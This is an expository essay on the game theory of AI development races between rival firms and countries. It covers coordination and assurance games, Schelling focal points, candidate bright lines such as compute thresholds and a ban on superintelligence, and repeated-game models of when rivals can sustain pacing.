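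*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that players in weakest-link games commit to matching the lowest contribution among the others. In the minimum-effort game, a student bound by such a promise would have earned $1.30 if everyone else chose 7, and never less than 70 cents. The commitment removes the risk of wasted effort, which is the main reason for distrust. But everyone choosing 1 would satisfy these promises just as well as everyone choosing 7, so the players still need to expect the same high level. A computer program can enforce the match only if it can observe the contributions, and outsiders can't easily measure how much care a company takes inside its own laboratory.

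Under a compulsory rule, firms don't have to trust each other to contribute. If a law made every firm pay 10 units into the common fund, each firm's payoff would rise from 10 to 20, so firms could rationally ask for a law requiring a payment that none of them would make alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar case for compulsory insurance. One serious AI accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power, so a mandate that prevented such an accident might raise AI companies' profits as well as protect the public.

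The effect of a safety rule depends heavily on who must follow it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a producer that builds a general-purpose system and specialists that later adapt it. The law can set a minimum safety investment for each. If it binds only the specialists, the producer can invest less in safety and leave them to meet the minimum. A weak rule can then make the final product less safe.

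A rule also works only while it stays in force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government until President Trump rescinded it in 2025. National laws also don't bind developers abroad. If the benefit depends on developers' combined efforts, domestic firms can still produce much of it without foreign ones. But if any single developer could cause a catastrophe, a national law protects the public only if foreign developers also hold back or are too far behind to cause one.

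## Focal points: agreeing on where to stop

Developers who trust one another enough to hold back must still agree on what holding back means. They could stop at a certain amount of computing power, a certain ability or a certain date. If one company thinks the agreement covers training and another thinks it covers only release, the second may train a new model in good faith and the first may conclude that it broke the agreement.

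The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many of his students chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point.

Steelman's *Thomas Schelling*, an interview from 2005, explains why the students chose Grand Central. Most students in New England in the 1950s attended men's or women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, and all their trains went to that station. When Schelling asked later students the same question, almost none of them chose Grand Central. The clock was still as good a place to wait, but students no longer had a reason to expect one another there.

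The idea came to him on a drive across the country with two college friends. After one of the three got separated from the others for a while in San Antonio, they spent an afternoon working out, separately, where they would meet if it happened again in any other city. They wanted a place that every city had exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to, and that they could reach by public transport. The town hall, the main police station and the main post office all qualified, and all three men chose the post office because they had arranged to collect their letters there along the way.

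Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea with pure coordination games, in which players want to give the same answer and do not care which one it is. In some of these games, people trying to match chose differently from people who were free to pick anything. For example, someone asked to pick any number may name a favourite, while someone trying to match a stranger does better with 1, because it comes first. But only a few tasks produced such a difference, so in many cases people may simply have named whatever came to mind.

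For a limit on AI to work, each developer therefore has to expect the others to adopt it, but the limit does not have to use the best available measure of danger. A better measure does not help until every developer knows that the others have switched to it.

Companies and governments can talk to each other, unlike the strangers in New York, but Schelling thought focal points matter in open negotiation too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* sets out his argument, which concerns talks with a fixed deadline. Just before the deadline, each side must make a last choice without hearing the other's reply. If everyone knows which deal would be obvious at that moment, negotiators can expect that deal earlier in the talks as well.

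### When each side prefers a different line

Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after an older version about a husband and wife.

AI developers could face the same problem when one is ahead. Under a freeze, everyone stops where they are, so the leader keeps its lead. Under a ceiling, everyone may advance to the same level, so the laggard can catch up. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that both prefer either rule to a race, and that they race if they fail to agree:

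| | Laggard backs a freeze | Laggard backs a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader backs a freeze** | 60, 50 | 30, 30 |
| **Leader backs a ceiling** | 30, 30 | 50, 60 |

Neither developer wants to race, and neither would break an agreement once they had one. But in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each backs its own preferred stopping point 60 per cent of the time, so they agree only 48 per cent of the time and each expects a payoff of 42. Either would do better by accepting the other's choice, which yields 50. If they could bind themselves to a coin toss, each would expect 55.

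A focal point could replace the coin, and Schelling expected it to. He argued that people who need to agree must accept whatever solution stands out, even if they prefer another. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that this often fails. They asked people to imagine choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, with a reward if their partner chose the same one. When the reward was $100 each, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two randomly paired people would match 82 per cent of the time. When one player would get $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got more, only 60 per cent chose it. Pairs would then match about 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than if they chose at random.

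Crawford and colleagues also ran a version for real money, in which players chose between the labels X and Y. When matching paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X and the expected matching rate was 64 per cent. When matching paid one player $5 and the other $6, with the label determining who got more, the expected rate fell to 46 per cent because most players chose the label that paid them more.

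Larger rewards do not necessarily help. In Parravano and Poulsen's *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (2015), 288 students each chose once between the labels A and B. These were the expected matching rates:

| Reward for matching | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **£0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60** | 75% | 50% |
| **£5 each, or £5 and £6** | 72% | 50% |
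| **£15 each, or £15 and £18** | 96% | 50% |

The highest stakes led almost everyone to choose the same label when payoffs were equal, but the label had no detectable effect at any stake when payoffs were unequal. This is discouraging for AI because it suggests that rivals who dread a race may still fail to agree on where to stop if each prefers a different point. However, the gap between the unequal payoffs in this experiment grew with the stakes, from 10 pence to £3. A shared danger could make any agreement more valuable without widening the gap between the two sides' preferred outcomes. Parravano and Poulsen note that comparing payoffs of £5 and £6 with payoffs of £15 and £16 would test this case, but they left that to future work.

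Making one option more conspicuous can restore some of the lost coordination. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022), players saw a pie with one red slice and tried to choose the same slice as their partner. As the number of white slices rose from one to ten, the proportion who chose the red slice rose by about 20 per cent, even when the two players preferred different slices. Adding white slices had little effect in most games where the possible agreements also differed in how large or how unequal the payoffs were. Those games are closer to real negotiations over AI, in which every proposed limit would burden some parties more than others.

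In a second experiment, the same players saw all the pies, and they chose the red slice more often in almost every game. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think people who recognised a useful solution in an easy case carried it over to harder ones. If governments learn in the same way, a modest agreement on an uncontroversial line could make a later agreement easier to reach.

Rivals from different countries may also find different solutions obvious. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, had more than a thousand people, mostly from India and the United States, play a game with three equilibria. Two gave the players very unequal payoffs, and the third gave them equal payoffs but slightly less in total. Players from the two countries tended to choose differently. An equal division may therefore seem the natural compromise to one side but not to the other.

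### Why a bright line helps

Companies could easily sign an agreement to develop AI "at a responsible pace", but it would be hard to keep because any of them could speed up by 5 per cent and still call its pace responsible. Its rivals, unsure whether it had broken the agreement, might speed up by 5 per cent as well. After enough such steps they would be racing again, without any clear point at which the agreement had ended.

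A bright line, meaning one that is sharp and widely known, prevents this drift. Training a model with 1 per cent more computing power than the rules allow may add almost no danger. But a company that does so knows where the limit is and knows that others will regard crossing it as a breach. Its rivals therefore learn something about its intentions from even a small violation, and they can respond before a large one. (How they might respond is a question about penalties.)

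The line between conventional and nuclear weapons works this way. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional bombardment, but any use of one would break a taboo that has lasted since 1945. The taboo did not follow automatically from the nature of the weapons. Schelling told Steelman that the Eisenhower administration repeatedly described nuclear weapons as weapons like any other. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations treated them as fundamentally different, and he believed their statements helped create the consensus against using them. That consensus grew stronger when Israel did not use nuclear weapons in the 1973 war against two Egyptian armies with no civilians nearby, and when the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan.

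Governments can thus help make a line focal by speaking and acting as if it matters. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, though, because the whole world would notice a nuclear explosion, while a company can train an AI system without outsiders knowing.

A good line for AI would be simple enough for everyone to describe the same way. It would be discrete, so that what it allows differs in kind, not just in degree, from what it forbids. Rivals could observe a breach, and the line would not give any of them an advantage over the others.

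### Training compute in law

The most developed proposals count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as its training compute. Laws usually express this in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. California chose 10²⁶ in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer above that threshold must publish transparency reports, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York also uses 10²⁶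 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

None of these thresholds requires a developer to stop, and they would come too late as stopping points. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs and said leading models were already at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A halt at any of the legal thresholds would mean withdrawing models already in use, so negotiators would need a new number.

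People looking for a common limit on training compute would probably choose another power of ten. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations is scarcely more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁸, but the round figure is more likely to occur to them. They could still disagree about which power of ten to use. European and Californian lawmakers both chose one, and their limits differ by a factor of ten.

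Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, but an outsider cannot work it out from the finished model alone. Under the AI Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the total includes computation used for initial training, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. A rival would need records of all three to check it.

A compute threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a model at the 10²⁶ threshold could do what had once required 8 × 10²⁶. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs)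 can give a small model much of a large one's ability with less computation.

The AI Act's explanatory text describes compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities and says the threshold should change with technology, and Article 51 gives the Commission the task of amending it. But if rivals agreed on a threshold among themselves, every revision would reopen the argument about where to set it, and each rival would again push for the number that suited it. They could avoid some of this by agreeing at the start on a formula for revisions, provided they could also agree on how to measure algorithmic progress.

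Exceptions create a similar trade-off. Under EU guidelines from July 2025, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model's actual capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This spares harmless models from unnecessary rules. In an agreement between rivals, however, it would make crossing the line weaker evidence of cheating, because the developer might have a valid exemption.

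### Lines based on what AI does

The United States and China have already declared one shared limit on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is simple and favours neither side. It is also fairly clear-cut, although a human who approves whatever a machine recommends would satisfy it in form only. Neither government can easily inspect the other's command system, so a breach might go unnoticed. Both leaders probably gave up little by making the statement, since neither had an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. It is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a limit that required them to give up something they wanted.

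A ban on superintelligence would require much more of them. Roussel and colleagues describe a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. "No superintelligence" is easy to remember, but the term has no agreed definition. Roussel and colleagues use what they consider the least controversial one, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two governments could accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular system "greatly" exceeded human performance, or did so in "virtually all" of these fields. They might also not learn that a system qualified until someone had built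 it, when a ban could no longer prevent the danger. The condition for lifting the ban is just as open to dispute, because nobody has specified how many scientists make a broad consensus.

Another possibility is to stop before AI systems can carry out AI research without people. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that governments define thresholds at which automated research would pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses.

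Full automation of research is a natural place to draw the line, but companies can approach it one task at a time, and an agreement that took effect only once the last task was automated might leave too little time to act. An earlier limit would be safer but harder to agree on, because 60 per cent automation does not stand out from 50 or 70.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting what companies use their chips for. Each company would log all its computing work and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, this share is 66 per cent without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it is 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic method could not withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors could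 then detect a large breach, but could not distinguish a very small one from measurement error. They would also need a shared rule for separating capabilities research from other work, which companies could dispute.

Rated by the four properties of a good line, the proposals compare roughly as follows:

| Proposed line | Simple | Discrete | Observable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on training compute** | Yes | Only through round numbers | With access to company records | No, it rewards better algorithms |
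| **Human control of nuclear use** | Yes | Mostly | Hardly | Yes |
| **No superintelligence** | In wording only | No | Perhaps too late | No, the leader gives up its lead |
| **No fully automated AI research** | Fairly | Only at the end point | With strict audits | No, it costs the most automated company most |

Keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons comes closest to a focal point, but it would hardly slow AI development. Limits that would slow it are harder to define or observe, and they affect rivals unequally.

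### Which rival a line favours

Critics of a slowdown often suspect that it would lock in the current leaders. This is a reasonable objection to a freeze. If every developer stopped training today, the company with the best model would still have it when the freeze ended, and would have faced no new competition in the meantime.

A ceiling that nobody has reached gives followers a chance to catch up, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop. A ban on superintelligence would have this effect, so a country that expects to stay ahead has more to lose from it than one that expects to stay behind. A limit on training compute would also reduce the advantage of owning more chips, though it would make better algorithms more valuable.

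Rules can also help leading developers less directly. Sacks argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ would impose costs on smaller developers and so could give better-funded laboratories an edge. That effect also depends on whether the law distinguishes developers by size. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, which protects small developers but makes the threshold more complicated.

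Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious laboratories and countries. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to give the United States more leverage in international negotiations. That leverage might help it get the line it prefers. But a longer lead would also make a freeze worse for China and a ceiling worse for the United States, so the two countries would have more to disagree about when choosing a line.

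The leader and the laggard could combine their favourite rules. They might freeze development for six months and then allow everyone to advance to a common ceiling, or the laggard might accept a permanent freeze in return for access to the leader's technology. In the invented game above, an even compromise would be worth 55 to each side, compared with 42 if both kept backing their own rule most of the time. Such a deal is more complicated than either rule alone, so the two sides could not count on both finding it obvious and would have to negotiate it explicitly.

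## Repeated play: when future racing deters racing now

A developer that sees a rival exceed an agreed limit can respond by racing too. This threat deters nobody in a single-round game, but developers train one model after another. If racing now leads rivals to race later, the later loss may outweigh the immediate gain, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The grim trigger

Suppose that two developers play the running prisoner's dilemma (*T* = 66, *R* = 60, *P* = 50, *S* = 34) repeatedly. A round lasts as long as one developer needs to notice and answer the other's move. Each developer follows a grim trigger strategy, holding back until either one races and then racing forever. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This discount factor reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

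A developer that always holds back gets *R* in every round. The whole stream is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which comes to *R*/(1 − δ). If it races instead, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the running example, this threshold is 6/16, or 0.375. A developer that races gains 6 once and loses 10 in every later round, so it doesn't have to care much about the future to be deterred. If developers valued each year at 90 per cent of the year before, the threat of future racing would deter a breach even if they took nine years to notice it.

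A developer that punishes a breach by racing suffers too, but the threat to do so is credible because mutual racing is an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by stopping alone. However, both would gain by stopping together, so they might start afresh after a breach. A developer that expects this has less reason to hold back in the first place.

Repetition does not remove the need for trust. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that each developer must decide at the start whether to follow the grim trigger or to race throughout. Two developers that follow the trigger average 60 a round. If one follows it and the other races, the racer averages 53.2 (counting later rounds for less) and its victim 46.8. Two racers get 50 each. These payoffs have the order of an assurance game, and the more the future counts, the less confidence in its rival a developer needs:

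| Discount factor δ | Confidence needed to follow the trigger |
|---|---|
| **0.375** | 100% |
| **0.5** | 80% |
| **0.8** | 32% |
| **0.9** | 16% |

Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends cooperation permanently. If each of two developers has a 2 per cent chance per round of wrongly appearing to race, their agreement lasts about 25 rounds on average. With ten developers, the average is between five and six rounds.

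A milder response can be enough. If both sides race for one round after a breach and then go back to holding back, the offender gains 6 and loses 10δ, so the threat works when δ is at least 0.6. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against each other. Tit for tat won both. It holds back in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, so it punishes a breach immediately and stops once the other side holds back. AI developers may not be able to punish so lightly, because even a short race could produce a system that nobody can control.

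### Many possible bargains, and a known last round

Game theorists knew the folk theorem in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. It shows that if a repeated game has no known end and the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone.

In the running example, a player can guarantee itself 50 by racing, so mutual restraint, with 60 each, is possible. Less equal bargains are possible too. If Column tolerated Row racing alone in every tenth round, Row would average 60.6 and Column 57.4. Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium. The theorem shows that restraint can last without an outside enforcer, but the players still have to settle on one of many bargains, which is the problem that focal points address.

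The theorem requires that the game have no known end. Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in round 100. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they race in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues note that racing in every round is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

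People do not always reason this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments in the early 1950s and found, as Flood and Dresher had, that players did not behave as the argument predicts. This was true of both "tutored" and "untutored" players. Governments and companies with expert advisers may reason further ahead, but the experiments suggest that players can cooperate early on even when they know when the game will end.

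A fixed end does less harm in an assurance game, where two developers that trust each other can hold back in every round, including the last. An expiry date is therefore most dangerous for an agreement that depends on the threat of punishment. If two developers in a prisoner's dilemma agreed to slow down until a set date and then race, each would have a reason to start early.

### When AGI ends the game

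The race to AGI may have a last round. If the first country to reach AGI keeps the prize for good, a rival cannot punish it by starting to race afterwards.

Abraham and colleagues build this into a repeated version of their model. In every round, two countries choose whether to race. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive and they play again. (This *p* is unrelated to the confidence threshold *p*\*.) Otherwise one country reaches AGI, both get the payoffs of the one-shot model, and the game ends. In each round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns, such as profits from lesser AI systems. Each earns *C* if both hold back and *D* if both race, while a country that races alone earns *F*.

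Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country chooses one course and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The second bracket is the gain from racing alone in the one-shot game, which is 6 in the running example. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *C* must exceed *F* by about 0.67. Countries that cannot change course cannot punish each other, so in a prisoner's dilemma restraint survives only if it earns more than racing alone while they wait for AGI. It might do so if customers strongly preferred careful developers.

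If the countries can respond to each other with a grim trigger, restraint is easier to sustain. The condition, rearranged, is

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the harm a permanent race would do to a country, through the shared danger and any lost interim returns. The right side is the country's gain from the one round in which it races alone. It has a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives in that round, and it may earn a higher interim return if AGI does not.

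In the running example, if interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, a country that keeps the agreement expects 60. A country that breaks it expects 66 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond and 50 if AGI arrives later. Keeping the agreement is therefore better when 10 > 16(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.375, the same as the earlier threshold for δ.

The threshold implies a time limit for detecting and answering a breach, which gets shorter as AGI seems closer. If AGI had an even chance of arriving in any given year, the threat would work as long as each country could detect and answer a breach within about 17 months. If it had an even chance of arriving in any given month, each would have about six weeks.

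Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant and suggest that future work let it vary. Suppose both countries expect *p* to fall below 0.375 on a known date and stay there. Each will race from that date, because AGI will probably arrive before any punishment. But if a race is certain to begin then, a country that starts one round earlier suffers no extra punishment, so both will race in that round too and, by the same reasoning, in the rounds before it. Widespread confidence about when AGI will arrive could therefore undo an agreement long before AGI arrives.

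A long wait for AGI does not always help either. Abraham and colleagues show that when *p* is close to 1, the condition depends almost entirely on whether *C* exceeds *D*. If racing in the running example earned each racer 2 more per round, perhaps because faster development means better products, restraint would survive only if *p* were between 0.5 and 0.75. Below that range, AGI is too likely to arrive before the punishment. Above it, the countries expect so many rounds of extra returns that the threat of a race no longer deters them.

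The model probably makes restraint look too easy, because a country that races alone for a round without reaching AGI keeps no lead from it. If its rival races in the next round, the two again have equal chances of coming first. In practice, the country that raced first would have better models and more experience than its rival, and would keep some of that advantage after the rival responded.

### Two firms that can change speed at any time

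*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh completed in September 2026, models a race in which leads do accumulate. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (a race) and can change it at any moment. Each firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

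A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is above the safety level, but not otherwise, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. As the firm moves further above that level, the risk stays the same or rises. The risk continues during a pause because the systems that exceed the safety level still exist.

Two numbers, α and β, describe how capability affects profit. When one firm's capability rises slightly, the proportional increase in its own profit is α times the rise, and the proportional fall in its rival's profit is β times the rise. With α = 2 and β = 1, half a unit of progress multiplies a firm's profit by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 39 per cent. Because α is greater than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance by the same amount.

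The firms can hold back without stopping. If both develop at speed *g*, which the paper calls pacing, their development does not outpace safety and they face no danger.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose that both firms start at the safety level and that disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever either is above it. If both race instead of pacing, each gains capability faster by 1 − *g*. A firm's own extra progress raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, and its rival's lowers it by (1 − *g*)β. Racing together therefore gives each firm a net gain of (1 − *g*)(α − β) but exposes it to the risk of disaster. Both firms prefer joint pacing when λ is above this net gain, which is the first cutoff.

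A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down when its rival will race regardless. If the two are level, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival still gets ahead of safety. But a firm with a small lead can slow to the pace of safety and keep both firms out of danger until its rival catches up. The firm gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids λ while it does this. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

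With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They divide the model into three cases:

| Disaster rate | Equilibrium behaviour | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Racing only | Deadlock |
| **0.5 to 1** | Racing or pacing | Assurance game |
| **Above 1** | Pacing only | Harmony |

None of these cases is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's speed at once. A firm that abandons joint pacing gains no lead if its rival matches it immediately, so it gets the payoff from a joint race instead of the temptation payoff, *T*. In terms of the grim trigger, the rounds are so short that δ is practically 1, and the threat deters racing whenever *R* exceeds *P*.

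*Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves a version of this for a wide range of profit functions. A grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if, at every point in the future, both firms would get at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing. If either would get less at any point, no strategy can. The proof also requires that the disaster rate never exceed the second cutoff. If it did, a leading firm might prefer to slow down rather than carry out its threat to race.

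The low-risk case can still be dangerous. In the example, a disaster rate of 0.4 means a 33 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, yet both firms would rather race because they count a disaster only as the end of their profits. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted everyone else's losses.

Cooperation between firms does not always reduce the danger. In the middle case, if the firms are patient enough and disaster is not too likely, both can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by steady pacing.

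Public statements by company heads fit the middle case best. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence because they committed neither man to anything.

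### The cost of slowing down first

An example from the middle case shows why a leader may hesitate. One firm is at the safety level with a lead of 0.1, and both firms discount the future at a rate of 3. The danger grows with the distance above the safety level, so the paper uses an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make a joint race from the safety level worth the same. Here the effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs.

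If the leader and its rival both race from the start, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and both then race, it expects 0.3396, having gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. If both instead pace once the rival has caught up, the leader expects about 0.370.

Slowing down first therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 per cent if the rival does not reciprocate and raises it by about 7 per cent if the rival does. The leader should slow down first if it thinks the rival is at least 17 per cent likely to reciprocate. But it gets no evidence about this until the rival has caught up, because a rival that intends to pace races until then, just like one that will never slow down.

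Firms can also race past the point where they would be willing to wait. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the same other numbers, two evenly matched firms already above the safety level will wait for safety to catch up only if this takes less than about 0.12 units of time. If it takes longer, both prefer to keep racing, because by waiting they would give up too much growth while still exposed to the danger of their existing systems. Racing together for just 0.12 units of time beyond the safety level is enough to put them in this position.

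Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that races gains little over one that keeps level with safety. The effect is weaker when the danger grows with the gap, because racing firms then get less far ahead of safety. Patience also helps in that case, because the worst dangers come later in the race, but it does not change the cutoffs when the disaster rate is constant.

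### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use their most capable models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of a breach late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this delay as a fixed lag, *L*. A firm's progress becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and danger, only when the firm deploys it, *L* units of time later. A firm can therefore race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even after its rival responds.

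Comparing two payoffs gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, and count payoffs from when the firms' current choices begin to affect profits. If both firms pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so each unit of initial profit flow has a discounted value of 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4.

While its rival still paces, a secret racer's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value at a combined rate of 3.9, so the net rate of decline is 2.4. If the rival never found out, racing would be worth 1/2.4, or about 0.417. Once the rival races too, the racer's profits grow at a rate of only 1, and the net rate of decline rises to 2.9. If the rival responded at once, racing would be worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. With a lag of *L*, it is worth

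*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term is the value of the period before the rival responds, and the second is the value of everything afterwards. Racing and pacing are equally good when *B*(*L*) = 0.4, which gives e^(−2.4*L*) ≈ 0.232 and *L* ≈ 0.61. Pacing therefore lasts only if the rival discovers hidden progress within about 0.61 units of time.

These units have no fixed length, so the lag cannot be converted into months. A firm that raced in secret for that long would gain enough capability to raise its profit flow 84 per cent above what it would have been with pacing. With any longer lag, it would gain too much for the prospect of a later race to deter it.

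The same calculation for other disaster rates gives these limits:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | None |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | Any |

Greater danger makes a secret race less attractive, so slower detection is enough to deter it. At a rate of 1 or more, racing would not be worthwhile even if the rival never found out. Quick detection and ways of making progress visible to rivals are most valuable when the danger is only just high enough to make joint pacing worthwhile. Visibility does not guarantee restraint, however, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every detection lag.

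### When faster monitoring makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which firms that stop can never restart. It assumes that the danger comes from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped cannot threaten to race again, but it can still expect its rival to follow if the technology has reached a point so dangerous that the rival, left alone at the frontier, would choose to stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the technology reaches that point. The argument also works with more than two firms.

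Delayed information can undermine this. If a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, it keeps developing in the meantime, which erodes the rival's profits and prolongs the danger. When the average delay is long enough (more than 15 units of time in the paper's numerical example), an equilibrium appears in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

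Fudenberg and Koh find that faster monitoring can hurt if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Suppose both firms plan to stop on an agreed date. Either could keep going a little longer and stop only once it had confirmed that the other had stopped. When news is slow, this is dangerous because the firm would have to keep racing through a long delay. Faster news shortens the delay, so each firm is more tempted to let the other stop first.

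In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. That can be enough, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, stopping together at once is an equilibrium. If it is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, news travels fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first. Better monitoring could therefore leave two wary firms worse off than before if it doesn't bring the delay below 0.56 units.

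### More firms, safety spending and disagreement

The main results in both models concern two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers more than two, but its firms each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research and cannot threaten one another. In its illustrative calibration, three racing firms take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If a common rule limited every firm's research share, the same progress would take 69 months.

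Adding firms makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given research share stays the same, because each bears a smaller part of the danger that its own speed adds. If one firm adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way. In principle, the threat of a future race could hold such a group to the common pace. But if one firm broke the agreement, a general race would punish the careful firms along with the offender. They might prefer to overlook a small breach, and a firm that foresaw this would have less reason to comply. (Sanctions aimed at the offender would avoid this problem.)

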